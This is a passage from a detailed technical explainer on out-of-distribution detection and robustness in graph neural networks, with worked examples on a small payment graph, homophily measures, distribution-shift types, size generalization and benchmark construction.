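# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Robustness in Graph Neural Networks

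## Graph neural networks and the two problems that shift creates

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). For each node, the network computes a short list of numbers, called a representation, from the features of the node and its neighbours. It then uses these representations to predict something about each node or about the whole graph. The data a GNN is used on often differ from the data it was trained on. An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the population that the training data represent, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a population that differs in a way that matters for the task. OOD inputs create two problems: detecting them and making correct predictions about them.

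The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each level. In the first, an online shop uses a GNN to detect fraudulent payments from their links to accounts, devices and payment tokens, and the fraudsters then change their methods. In the second, a laboratory uses a GNN to screen candidate molecules, and some of them have a scaffold (structural core) that was absent from the training data.

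### One layer, worked on four payments

Three tables describe a graph. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Y holds the labels, which are often available for only a few nodes.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which later work commonly takes as its baseline. One layer takes the current representations H (at the start, H = X) and returns

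H′ = ReLU(Â H W).

The matrix Â mixes each node's row of features with the rows of its neighbours. It includes a link from every node to itself, so that each node keeps part of its own features. The link between nodes i and j has weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of links at node i, including the self-link. This mixing is usually called "neighbour averaging", although it is a normalized sum rather than a true average because the weights in a row need not add up to one. The weight matrix W, which is learned in training and shared by all nodes, then recombines the mixed features. Finally, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

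Suppose there are four payments, where a, b and c all link to one another and d links only to c. Counting each payment's link to itself, the link counts are 3, 3, 4 and 2. Each payment has two features: the age in years of the paying account, and the card count, which is the number of other accounts that have used the same card. Suppose also that the trained W gives two outputs. The first is the account age, which is evidence of a legitimate payment. The second is twice the card count minus the account age, which is evidence of fraud.

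| Payment | Features | After mixing with neighbours | After W | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.58) | (0.96, 0.20) | (0.96, 0.20) |
| b | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.58) | (0.96, 0.20) | (0.96, 0.20) |
| c | (1, 2) | (3.66, 0.50) | (3.66, −2.66) | (3.66, 0) |
| d | (8, 0) | (4.35, 0.71) | (4.35, −2.94) | (4.35, 0) |

In the first mixed number for c, a and b contribute 0.29 each, c itself contributes 0.25, and d contributes 8/√8, or 2.83. The sum is 3.66, although the account behind c is only a year old. A second layer would repeat the step on the last column, and the results for a and b would then include a small contribution from d through c.

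Most GNNs gather information from neighbours and then transform it, a pattern called message passing. They differ mainly in how they gather. GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), keeps a node's own representation separate from the neighbourhood summary and concatenates them before applying the weights. Graph attention networks learn how much each neighbour should count. Using the links can improve accuracy substantially. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network without neighbour averaging.

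### Logits, softmax and misplaced confidence

The last layer of a classifier omits the ReLU and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence.

If the second layer of the example repeats the mixing and otherwise leaves the two numbers unchanged, payment d has logits of 3.47 for "legitimate" and 0 for "fraudulent", and softmax gives 97% for legitimate. Payment a, an everyday purchase, gets 83%. Suppose that the training data contained no account older than three years, and that d follows the new fraud pattern, in this case a payment by thieves who have taken over an eight-year-old account. The network is then wrong about d, and more confident about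 it than about a, which resembles the training data. If the account were sixteen years old, the confidence would rise to 99.8%.

Part of the trouble is that softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and reserves none for "none of these". The rest comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate beyond their data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and each logit is a linear function plus a constant within each region. An input that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing one pulls away from the others and its probability tends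 to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. Dividing the logits by a constant (temperature scaling) does not prevent it, because the gap still grows without limit. The paper also shows that radial basis function networks, which sum bumps centred on the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data, so softmax alone does not explain the overconfidence.

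The same argument applies to a GCN with ReLU, since on a fixed graph the mixing step is linear in the features. But the theorem requires features that can grow without bound. Account ages and payment amounts come close enough to that, unlike features that record only which words occur in a document. The theorem also concerns only features, so it does not apply to a payment with ordinary features and strange links.

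On familiar data, GNNs tend to be under-confident instead. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, report that this is typical, so among predictions with an average confidence of 0.8, more than 80% are correct. They trace part of the effect to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which in the final layer acts like a temperature above 1 and flattens the probabilities. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the two findings are compatible because over-confidence occurs far from the training data and under-confidence close to it.

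Evidence from real graphs on the cases in between is mixed. *CGRL* (2026) plots softmax confidence on Cora, a network of research papers and their citations, and on a variant with a shift in the number of links per node. The values are heavily concentrated near the top, but the histogram does not show how many of those predictions were wrong. In *When LLMs meet open-world graph learning* (2025), nodes from classes absent in training received visibly flatter probabilities than nodes from known classes, most of which had an entropy (a measure of spread) below 0.2. This result is a good reason to try low confidence as a warning sign, but not to rely on it, since inputs like payment d would not trigger it.

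### Linked nodes and separate graphs

In a node-level task, the items to classify are nodes of one graph, like the payments, and the links make them depend on one another. With L layers, a node's logits depend on everything within L steps of it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore define detection for a node together with its surrounding subgraph in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, whereas image detectors judge each picture independently. In the example of the four payments, the second number for c after the first layer would be 0.33 without d, a modest hint of fraud from the shared card, but with d attached it is 0. An OOD node can thus alter the prediction for an ID neighbour, and ID neighbours can make an OOD node look more normal than it is.

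In a graph-level task, each item is a whole graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The network might predict whether the molecule inhibits HIV replication. After the last message-passing layer, a pooling step, such as a sum or mean over the atoms, combines the node representations into one vector, which a classifier uses to make the prediction. Molecules do not link to other molecules, so they can again be treated as separate items. The difficulty is now within each graph. Cai and colleagues note that a graph can be unfamiliar even when its parts are familiar, and that pooling can hide this novelty if it gives more weight to patterns that help distinguish known classes.

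### Whether the test nodes were there in training

A node-level experiment is transductive if the test nodes are already in the graph during training, without their labels. Kipf and Welling used this set-up on Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven classes. They trained with 20 labels per class but used the feature vectors of all the papers, so every averaging step included the test papers' words and citations. An experiment is inductive if the test nodes, or entire test graphs, arrive only after training. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for cases like this, such as new posts on Reddit and protein networks from other organisms. The distinction is more about the set-up than the model. *Machine Learning on Graphs*, a 2020 taxonomy, notes that a GCN can run inductively too, though its learned filters may depend heavily on the graph it was trained on.

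*Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats nodes from certain classes as OOD, masking their labels but leaving the nodes in the training graph. The network therefore mixes the features of these "unseen" nodes into their neighbours while fitting its weights. A shop has no access to next month's fraud during training, so a good transductive detection result is weaker evidence for the shop than a good inductive one.

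### Homophily

Neighbour averaging helps most readily when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have the same class, and heterophily is the opposite. Citation networks are homophilous because papers mostly cite papers in their own area. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) gives fraudsters as an example of heterophily, since they rarely connect to other fraudsters.

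The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. If a, b and c are legitimate and d is fraudulent, three of the four edges qualify and the value is 0.75, which looks high. But legitimate payments hold seven of the eight edge ends, so links drawn at random would score about as well. Adjusted homophily corrects for this:

h_adj = (h_edge − Σ pₖ²) / (1 − Σ pₖ²),

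where pₖ is the share of edge ends that belong to class k. Here Σ pₖ² is (7/8)² + (1/8)², or 0.78, and the adjusted value is −0.14. By this measure the little graph has no homophily at all. Platonov and colleagues recommend the adjusted version because it allows comparison between graphs with different numbers and sizes of classes, and *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) still reports both. Low homophily does not make neighbours useless. If fraudsters link only to legitimate accounts, a neighbour's class still carries information, and Platonov and colleagues propose a separate measure, label informativeness, for that.

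### Covariate shift and concept shift

A classifier estimates P(Y | X, A), the probability of the labels given the features and the links. The full distribution of the data is this quantity times P(X, A), and either factor can change. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graphs under shift, define the two cases strictly:

- In covariate shift, P(X, A) changes and P(Y | X, A) stays the same.
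- In concept shift, P(Y | X, A) changes and P(X, A) stays the same.

The molecule with an unseen scaffold is a case of covariate shift. The collection of molecules has changed, but whether a given compound inhibits the virus has not. Concept shift would occur at the shop if payments with the same ages, cards and links as before became fraudulent more often.

Detecting strict concept shift requires labels, such as confirmed reports of fraud, because P(X, A) is unchanged. Any score computed from X and A alone therefore keeps its old distribution, and no threshold on it will raise more alarms than before. Gui and colleagues concede that they could not build pure concept shift, since their way of producing it inevitably changes the inputs as well. *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, under which P(Y | X, A) must change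 and P(X, A) may change too. This is convenient for cases like payment d, whose account age never occurred in training. P(X, A) has certainly shifted there, and the training data provide no fraud rate for such accounts to compare with the new one.

### Flagging the input or predicting it anyway

OOD detection gives each node or graph a score and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. The score may be computed from the logits, as the energy score is, or from something else. A flagged payment goes to a human reviewer, and a flagged molecule goes to further validation. The detector succeeds if it flags the OOD inputs, even if the classifier would have misclassified them.

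Robustness under shift, or OOD generalization, means keeping predictions accurate when the data changes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data. Guo and colleagues formulate the robust goal as choosing the model parameters that minimize the worst expected loss across environments, where an environment is a group of data from one set of conditions, such as one month's payments or one family of scaffolds. The worst case has to include environments that nobody has observed, so methods need some assumption about what stays constant across environments. In *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use "generalization" only for methods that train without any data from the new population, and "adaptation" for methods that have such data, either during training or afterwards, when only the trained model is available.

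Even a perfect detector provides no usable prediction for the new molecule, and a robust model may predict most new molecules well but give no warning about the rest. The two aims can also conflict on a single input. If the model is as accurate on the new scaffold as on the old ones, flagging the molecule leads to a laboratory test of little benefit. Cai and colleagues therefore define OOD according to the task. A graph of a known class from a new source counts as ID and should pass when the target is new classes, but it is OOD and the detector should flag it when the target is a new source.

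## Deciding what counts as a shift, and how graphs differ from images and text

Researchers must decide which kind of change should lead to rejection before they compute a score. Suppose a laboratory's network sorts molecules by the protein they block, and a test set holds 300 molecules. One hundred belong to known classes and come from the usual supplier, 100 belong to known classes and come from a new supplier, and 100 come from the usual supplier but belong to a class that was absent in training. A detector flags exactly the molecules from the new supplier. It is perfect if the goal is to detect new suppliers, but if the goal is to detect new classes, it raises 100 false alarms and misses every OOD molecule. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random ID item, with half credit for ties, so chance is 50%. On these molecules, the detector's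 AUROC is 100% for new suppliers and 25% for new classes.

Benchmarks disagree on whether an input that has changed but kept its class counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. Its "full-spectrum" tests add corrupted and restyled pictures to the ID side, and the paper reports that every current approach struggles with this. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks whose nodes carry text, counts a node as OOD once synonyms and typing errors replace part of its text, even though its class is unchanged. Both choices are reasonable, but a detector's good result under one is little evidence that it would do well under the other.

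In experiments on text, the better method for detecting one target was the worse one for the other. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares softmax confidence with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. With short film reviews as ID and longer ones from another site as OOD, perplexity reached an AUROC of 97.9% and confidence 66.2%. With news from unseen categories as OOD, perplexity reached 60.2% and confidence 78.9%. The paper explains this difference by splitting an input into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. By Bayes' rule, P(label | input) is proportional to P(semantic features | label) × P(label). The background features cancel, so even an ideal confidence score cannot detect a change in them.

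Failing to detect a shift is not always a fault. The classifier trained on film reviews was 94.4% accurate on business reviews from Yelp, slightly better than on its own test data, and its confidence separated the two kinds of review at only 57.5%. A user who wants to reject inputs that the classifier cannot handle has no reason to reject the Yelp reviews. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found that some detectors did worse than chance on the same kind of shift, probably because the longer Yelp reviews contain more clues and make classifiers more confident.

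### What can change in a graph

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* that most data outside graphs can shift only in their features or in how the features relate to the label. A graph also has edges, which can change alone or together with everything else. Their tests separate nodes by structure, using popularity, locality or density.

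| What changes | Example | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Product descriptions switch from "eco-friendly" to "sustainable" | Which products people buy together |
| Edges | Customers start to buy different products together | The descriptions |
| The match between edges and features or labels | A hijacked social media account posts text that is out of character | The friendships, and the range of texts on the network |
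| The set of classes | A citation network gains papers from a new field | The classes already known |
| Size | The new molecules have many more atoms | The kinds of atoms and bonds |

The shift in the third row has no equivalent in a set of separate images. Wang and colleagues simulate it by swapping texts between nodes, which replaces the feature matrix X with PX, where P is a permutation matrix. This reorders the rows of X and leaves the adjacency matrix A unchanged. Checking only the texts or only the edges would therefore reveal nothing, so the detector must compare each node's text with its position in the graph. Swaps within one class are even subtler, because each node's new text still fits its label.

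In practice, the properties listed in the rows rarely change one at a time. Cai and colleagues give the example of unknown classes appearing in a domain whose features have also shifted. A detector that raises an alarm in this case may have responded to either change, and we can't determine which from the alarm alone.

### How one shifted node moves its neighbours

Payment d in the earlier example hid a hint of fraud at its neighbour c, which cannot happen between separate pictures. Plain averaging over a node and its three neighbours shows the size of the effect:

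hᵢ = (xᵢ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 4.

If the features of node 1 shift by δ, hᵢ moves by δ/4, even though node i itself has not changed. If all three neighbours shift by δ, hᵢ moves by 3δ/4. If node i has d neighbours and one of them shifts by δ, hᵢ moves by δ/(d + 1), which is δ/2 for a node with one neighbour and δ/100 for a hub with 99.

The shifted node also loses most of its own signal. If node 1 has three neighbours too, its representation moves by only δ/4, the same as theirs. After a second round of averaging, node 1 stays at δ/4, its neighbours drop to δ/8, and nodes two steps away move by δ/16, provided that every node has three neighbours and there are no short cycles nearby. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from the neighbourhood summary, so it would preserve the full δ at node 1. Node 1's neighbours would still receive δ/3 through a summary that averages over three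 nodes.

Song and Wang (2022), in *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes*, found that this contamination slightly reduced classification accuracy on four graphs. They held out some classes as OOD, trained a GCN on each graph, and compared its accuracy on ID nodes with and without the ID–OOD edges. Removing these edges raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.7% on the citation network Cora, from 81.2% to 83.2% on Amazon-Computers, a network of products that people buy together, and by 0.2 points on the other two graphs. Removing only half of them on one of the graphs lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because even a link to an OOD node can connect parts of the graph that carry useful labels.

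Neighbours helped detection overall. Using the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the score on Cora, Song and Wang found that a GCN detected OOD nodes far better than a network that ignored the edges. Removing the ID–OOD edges improved detection further, while removing the edges among ID nodes or among OOD nodes made it much worse. A deployed detector cannot remove only the ID–OOD edges, because that requires knowing which nodes are OOD.

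The important property here is ID–OOD mixing, or how often edges join an ID node to an OOD node. Homophily is only a partial guide to it. Two nodes of the same class are either both ID or both OOD, so if 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, at most 20% join an ID node to an OOD node. But as Cai and colleagues note, neighbours from different known classes are both ID, so a graph can have low homophily and hardly any mixing. An OOD node may also have mostly ID neighbours even if mixing is rare in the graph as a whole. The effect of averaging detection scores over edges also depends on mixing.

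OOD nodes are also harder to keep out of the training data than OOD images. Song and Wang describe a web crawler that gathers papers on artificial intelligence by following references. Some references lead to neuroscience or mathematics, and the irrelevant papers can outnumber the relevant ones.

### Judging similarity and edits by eye

Image benchmarks use human judgement to vary the difficulty of a test. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues use pictures of other objects as "near" OOD data, and digits, textures and scenes as "far" OOD data. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near sets as differing only in meaning, and far sets as also differing visibly in style. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 88.0% on the near sets and 90.7% on the far sets. But on CIFAR-100 it did worse on the far sets (77.8%) than on the near sets (80.3%), so a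 difference that is obvious to a person may not make OOD images easier to detect. The gap on ImageNet is clearer (76.0% near, 85.2% far) but less informative, because Zhang and colleagues could not sort the sets by meaning with 1,000 classes and instead grouped them by how well detectors did.

Graph studies can do the same when the classes have informative names. Wang and colleagues ask a language model to pick OOD classes that are similar to the ID classes, as theory is to machine learning, or different from them, as music is from machine learning. Fraud rings and anonymous communities may have no descriptions to compare.

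People can also check whether an edited picture keeps its label. The corrupted photographs in *OpenOOD v1.5* cover 15 types of damage at five severities, and a dog remains recognizable in most of them. Edits that keep the label also make good training data. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of a picture, raised one detector's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%. Inspection can correct test data too, but people don't always do it, even when it is easy. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that several popular OOD image sets contained objects from ID classes, and that removing those pictures in some cases more than halved the share of OOD images that detectors wrongly accepted.

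Deleting one bond from a molecule barely changes its drawing but may produce a compound with different effects, and only a chemist or an experiment can determine whether the label still holds. The same uncertainty arises when an edge is added to a payment network. Two detectors that Cai and colleagues survey are designed to work around this problem. GOOD-D learns from several views of a graph without perturbing it, and SGOOD makes only edits that preserve substructures, such as rings in a molecule. These restrictions make label changes less likely, but they do not prove that an edited graph keeps its label.

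### General pretrained encoders

An image detector can start from a network pretrained on a very large dataset. Zhang and colleagues test some detectors with general encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, and the text experiments above start from the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. These models were trained on data far more varied than a typical single-task training set. A general encoder for all kinds of graphs is harder to build because graphs do not share a vocabulary. The first feature may be an account's age in one graph and an atom's type in another, and an edge may represent a purchase or a chemical bond.

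Work from 2025 narrows the gap for graphs with text on their nodes. Cai and colleagues describe GLIP-OOD, which uses GraphCLIP, a pretrained graph foundation model, to compare a node's graph representation with written class names. GLIP-OOD needs no labelled nodes from the task, and a language model can propose names for the unknown classes. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a language model with the names of the ID classes and the text of some unlabelled nodes, then trains the classifier using the nodes that the model matches to none of those classes as presumed OOD examples.

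Both methods get much of their general knowledge from text. They are evidence that pretrained models can help on citation and product networks, but much weaker evidence that they can help with payments, which may be described by a few numbers and contain little text.

### Where the contrast is overstated

Most of the difficulties caused by neighbours arise when the items are nodes in one graph. Whole molecules are separate items, as images are, so the standard image set-up needs little change. One dataset supplies the ID items and another supplies the OOD items.

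The boundary between graphs and text is also blurred, because a paper in a citation network is both a document and a node. Any text detector can score its abstract alone. A person can see when an edit changes the abstract's meaning, as when Wang and colleagues turn "recent advances" into "ancient advances", but would struggle to judge whether a rewired citation list still suits the paper.

Size is a problem for text too. Longer passages have lower total probability, so the 2021 comparison of text detectors averaged over words or word pieces to keep length from biasing the score. Graphs have the added problem that a change in the number of nodes can also change each node's surroundings.

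### Training on small graphs and testing on large ones

A GNN can run on a graph of any size because its weights do not depend on the number of nodes, but its output may not be accurate at every size. This matters because labels for large graphs are often difficult to obtain, for example when each label is the solution to a hard optimization problem.

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, base their answer on local patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature, which they assume to be one of finitely many categories. Its d-pattern consists of its own (d − 1)-pattern and a count of each (d − 1)-pattern among its neighbours. If all nodes have the same feature, the 1-pattern is just the number of neighbours. In the graph of four payments, ignoring features and self-links, a and b have two neighbours each, c has three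 and d has one. The 2-pattern of a is "two neighbours, of which one has two links and one has three", and b has the same pattern. The argument then has three steps:

1. A GNN with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. It cannot tell a from b.
2. For any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some GNN with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs.
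3. Correct outputs on the patterns in small graphs therefore do not determine the outputs on new patterns. If every large graph contains at least one new pattern, some GNN with at most d + 3 layers is perfect on the small graphs and as wrong as one likes on the large ones.

A network can count the edges in a graph by adding up the number of links at each node and halving the total, which is right for any graph. A second network might do the same but count zero for any node with more than ten links. If no node in the training graphs has more than ten links, both networks have zero training error.

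A change in graph size alone can produce new patterns. If each pair of nodes is linked with probability 0.3, the average node has about 15 neighbours in a graph of 50 nodes and about 45 in a graph of 150, so the two graphs may have no pattern in common.

Yehudai and colleagues tested whether training finds a bad solution when a good one is available. They labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed "teacher" GNN and trained a "student" GNN to match it. The student was wider than the teacher, so it could represent a solution that works at every size. Training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and the error on held-out graphs of that size was practically zero. With the edge probability p fixed at 0.3, the error grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. The students generalized much better when p fell as the graphs grew, keeping the average number of neighbours constant. On test graphs of 100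 nodes, the error was lowest at p = 0.15, which gives nodes about as many neighbours as in training. Deeper networks did worse, as the theory would suggest, since 2-patterns make finer distinctions than 1-patterns and are more likely to be new.

They also trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested on the largest tenth. The distance in the table ranges from 0, when small and large graphs have the same mix of patterns, to 1, when they share none.

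| Dataset | Pattern distance | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1 | 56.5% | 41.1% |
| Twitch (social) | 1 | 69.7% | 60.5% |
| IMDB-Binary (social) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% |

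Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.5%, so the problem also affects real graphs. The size of the drop was only loosely related to pattern distance. NCI1 lost almost ten points at a distance of 0.16, while Proteins lost nothing at 0.48. Results on large graphs also varied by three to nine points between runs. A large distance is a reason to test on larger graphs, but the test is still worth running when the distance is small.

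Pretraining on the patterns raised average accuracy on the large graphs to 67.5%. During pretraining, the network learned to predict how often each feature occurs at each distance from a node, using nodes from both small and large graphs. The method therefore requires unlabelled large graphs in advance.

### Replies to the local-pattern argument

Another line of theory, based on graphons, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. A graphon is a function that gives the probability of a link between any two points between 0 and 1, so a single graphon can generate graphs of different sizes. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a GNN can transfer between two graphs from the same graphon, with an error bound that shrinks as both graphs grow. *Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the smaller graph dominates the error.

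Random graphs with a fixed p come from the simplest graphon, a constant, yet the students failed on them. This differs from the graphon result largely because of scaling. Yehudai and colleagues use a network that sums the neighbours' representations. If every node has feature x, the sum is about npx, so it triples when n goes from 50 to 150. The graphon limit corresponds to dividing the sum by n, which leaves about px at every size. If the average number of neighbours instead stays at k, the plain sum stays at about kx, and dividing it by n would shrink it towards zero. The right scaling therefore depends on how the average number of neighbours changes with n.

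*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma et al., 2025) turns this into a general condition. It starts from a choice of which small and large graphs count as equivalent, for instance a graph and the version in which m identical copies replace each node. A model transfers across sizes if it gives equivalent graphs equivalent outputs and its output changes continuously over the resulting space of graphs. The right equivalence depends on the task. Replacing each node with m copies leaves the density of edges unchanged but multiplies their number by m², so a model that respects this equivalence can estimate density but cannot count edges. Treating a graph as equivalent to itself with isolated nodes added preserves the number of edges but not the density. This approach rules out the bad solutions by restricting the network, but it requires deciding beforehand what should stay the same.

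Recent experiments mostly indicate that a node's surroundings matter more than the size of the graph. *Landmark-Based Node Representations for Shortest Path Distance Approximations in Random Graphs* (2025) keeps the average number of neighbours at five while graph size grows. GNNs trained on 100-node graphs estimated distances in 12,800-node graphs as well as a baseline that searches the graph directly. *Distance-Preserving Embeddings in Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* (2026) extends the result to sixteen real networks and attributes it to similar local structure.

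Larger graphs can be harder for a model when they have hubs, because in many networks the largest hub gains links as the network grows. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models of dynamical processes on graphs of 64 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192. Error rose with graph size, and it rose much more when the number of links was very uneven across nodes. The task also matters. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), models trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% in performance at assigning nodes to communities when tested on graphs of up to 700 nodes. When the task was counting triangles in a whole graph, a standard message-passing network that had solved the small cases failed on the large ones, while two models with more global components still did well.

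Predictions can be easier on larger graphs. In a small synthetic test in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026), a linear model was trained only on ten-node graphs, using normalized statistics of each whole graph. Its error fell as the test graphs grew, because more nodes give a better estimate of the same underlying quantities.

One result fits the local-pattern account poorly. *Going with the Flow* (2025) trained GNNs on a task based on the maximum flow through a network and found that transfer across sizes was best on the densest graphs, where the number of neighbours should change most with size. It suggests that maximum flow may behave more consistently across sizes in dense graphs, or that their uniform structure may lead to more general features. New patterns therefore make failure possible but not certain, which is also all that the theorems show. *Unifying Graph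 Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) still lists which structural statistics control transfer as an open question. For biological graphs two to ten times larger than those in training, it cites an explanation based on the graph's spectrum and average cycle length, but notes that nobody has established this for other kinds of graph.

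## Building a shifted test set

To test a detector, researchers need nodes already known to be ID or OOD. They can alter a graph or divide real data by class, region or date. If they alter a graph, they know what caused the shift, but the altered nodes may contain artifacts that real data would not have. Dividing real data gives a genuine shift, but several properties usually change together.

Wu and colleagues did both in 2023 to test GNNSafe, their energy-based detector, and later studies reuse several of their test sets. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence, the simplest detector they tried, which treats low confidence as the sign of an OOD node. Amazon-Photo is a co-purchase network like Amazon-Computers, and Coauthor-CS links computer scientists who have written a paper together.

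| Construction | ID nodes | OOD nodes | AUROC of softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | The original graph | A graph from a stochastic block model | Cora 70.9%, Amazon-Photo 98.3%, Coauthor-CS 95.3% |
| Interpolated features | The original graph | Nodes with blended features | Cora 85.4%, Amazon-Photo 97.3%, Coauthor-CS 97.1% |
| Class holdout | Some of the classes | The remaining classes | Cora 91.4%, Amazon-Photo 94.0%, Coauthor-CS 94.9% |
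| Region (Twitch) | German network | Spanish, French and Russian networks | 37.7%, 21.8%, 41.2% |
| Year (arXiv) | Papers from before 2015 | Papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 | 61.7%, 63.1%, 67.0% |

### Altered graphs and held-out classes

A stochastic block model sorts the nodes into groups and links each pair with a probability that depends only on their groups. All nodes in a group therefore have the same expected number of links, so the graph lacks the hubs found in most real networks, and if links are sparse it has few triangles. A detector that does well on this test can recognize an artificial graph but may still miss a realistic change, such as customers starting to buy different products together.

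Interpolation blends the features of randomly chosen nodes. Wang and colleagues use this version of it in their 2025 benchmark:

x̃ᵢ = (1 − s) xᵢ + s (w xⱼ + (1 − w) xₖ),

where j and k are random nodes, w is a random number between 0 and 1, and s is the strength of the shift. Blending tends to shorten the vectors. If the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, s = w = 0.5 gives a vector of length 0.61. A detector could pick out such nodes by length alone, whatever their content.

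Class holdout uses only real nodes and edges, and it matches the common aim of detecting new classes. It does not test shifts within the known classes. It also changes the classifier, whose accuracy on Cora's ID nodes was 88.9% with some classes held out and about 75% with all seven. The Cora results in the table therefore come from classifiers of different quality.

### Regions and years

In the Twitch data, nodes are players, links are friendships, and the features describe the games each person plays. The classifier predicts whether a player streams mature content. All three softmax results are below 50%, which means the classifier was usually more confident about foreign players than about German ones. It is hard to say why, because the regional networks differ in size, link density and spread of link counts. The networks also have no links to one another, so this test does not cover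 OOD nodes that affect their ID neighbours.

The results for separate regions are safer to use than the averages in Wu and colleagues' summary table, some of which are wrong. ODIN, a detector designed for images that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, scored 83.8%, 59.8% and 58.7% on the three regions. These average 67.4%, but the summary table gives 58.2%. For three other detectors, the table lists the Russian result as the average. GNNSafe's average of 66.8% is correct, so without OOD training data it was about level with ODIN rather than almost nine points ahead.

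The arXiv papers have the same 40 subject areas before and after the cut, so the split tests for a change of period rather than for new classes. Papers from 2015 and 2016 serve as OOD training data for the detectors that use outlier exposure. This leaves a gap between the in-distribution papers and the test papers, which probably makes the test easier than deployment, where a network trained on papers up to 2014 would first be applied to papers from 2015. Date is also confounded with popularity because, as Bazhenov and colleagues point out, older papers have had longer to collect citations.

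### Splitting one graph by its structure

Many graphs have no dates or regions to split by, and the GOOD benchmark splits its node-level data mostly by features, such as the number of words in a paper. Bazhenov and colleagues instead split nodes by one of three structural properties, which they can calculate for any graph.

Popularity is a node's PageRank, the share of time that a random walker spends there in the long run. At each step the walker restarts at a random node with probability r, and otherwise follows a random link from the current node. The vector π of PageRanks satisfies

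π = (1 − r) A D⁻¹ π + r p,

where D is the diagonal matrix of link counts and p holds the restart probabilities, which are 1/n for each of n nodes. The split imitates a labelling effort that begins with the most visited web pages or the most cited papers.

Locality uses the same formula, but the walker always restarts at one node, so p is 1 for that node and 0 elsewhere. This is personalized PageRank, and the starting node is the one with the highest ordinary PageRank. Nodes near it get high values, much as a crawler that follows links from one page finds the nearby pages first. The simpler shortest-path distance would give little control over the size of the training set, because it takes only whole-number values and the number of nodes at each distance can grow exponentially.

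Density is the local clustering coefficient,

cᵢ = 2γᵢ / (dᵢ(dᵢ − 1)),

where dᵢ is the number of neighbours, now without the self-link, and γᵢ is the number of links among them. It is the share of pairs of neighbours that link to each other, and it counts as zero for a node with one neighbour. Bazhenov and colleagues chose it because most standard GNNs cannot count triangles.

For the four payments of the earlier example, with r = 0.15, the values are:

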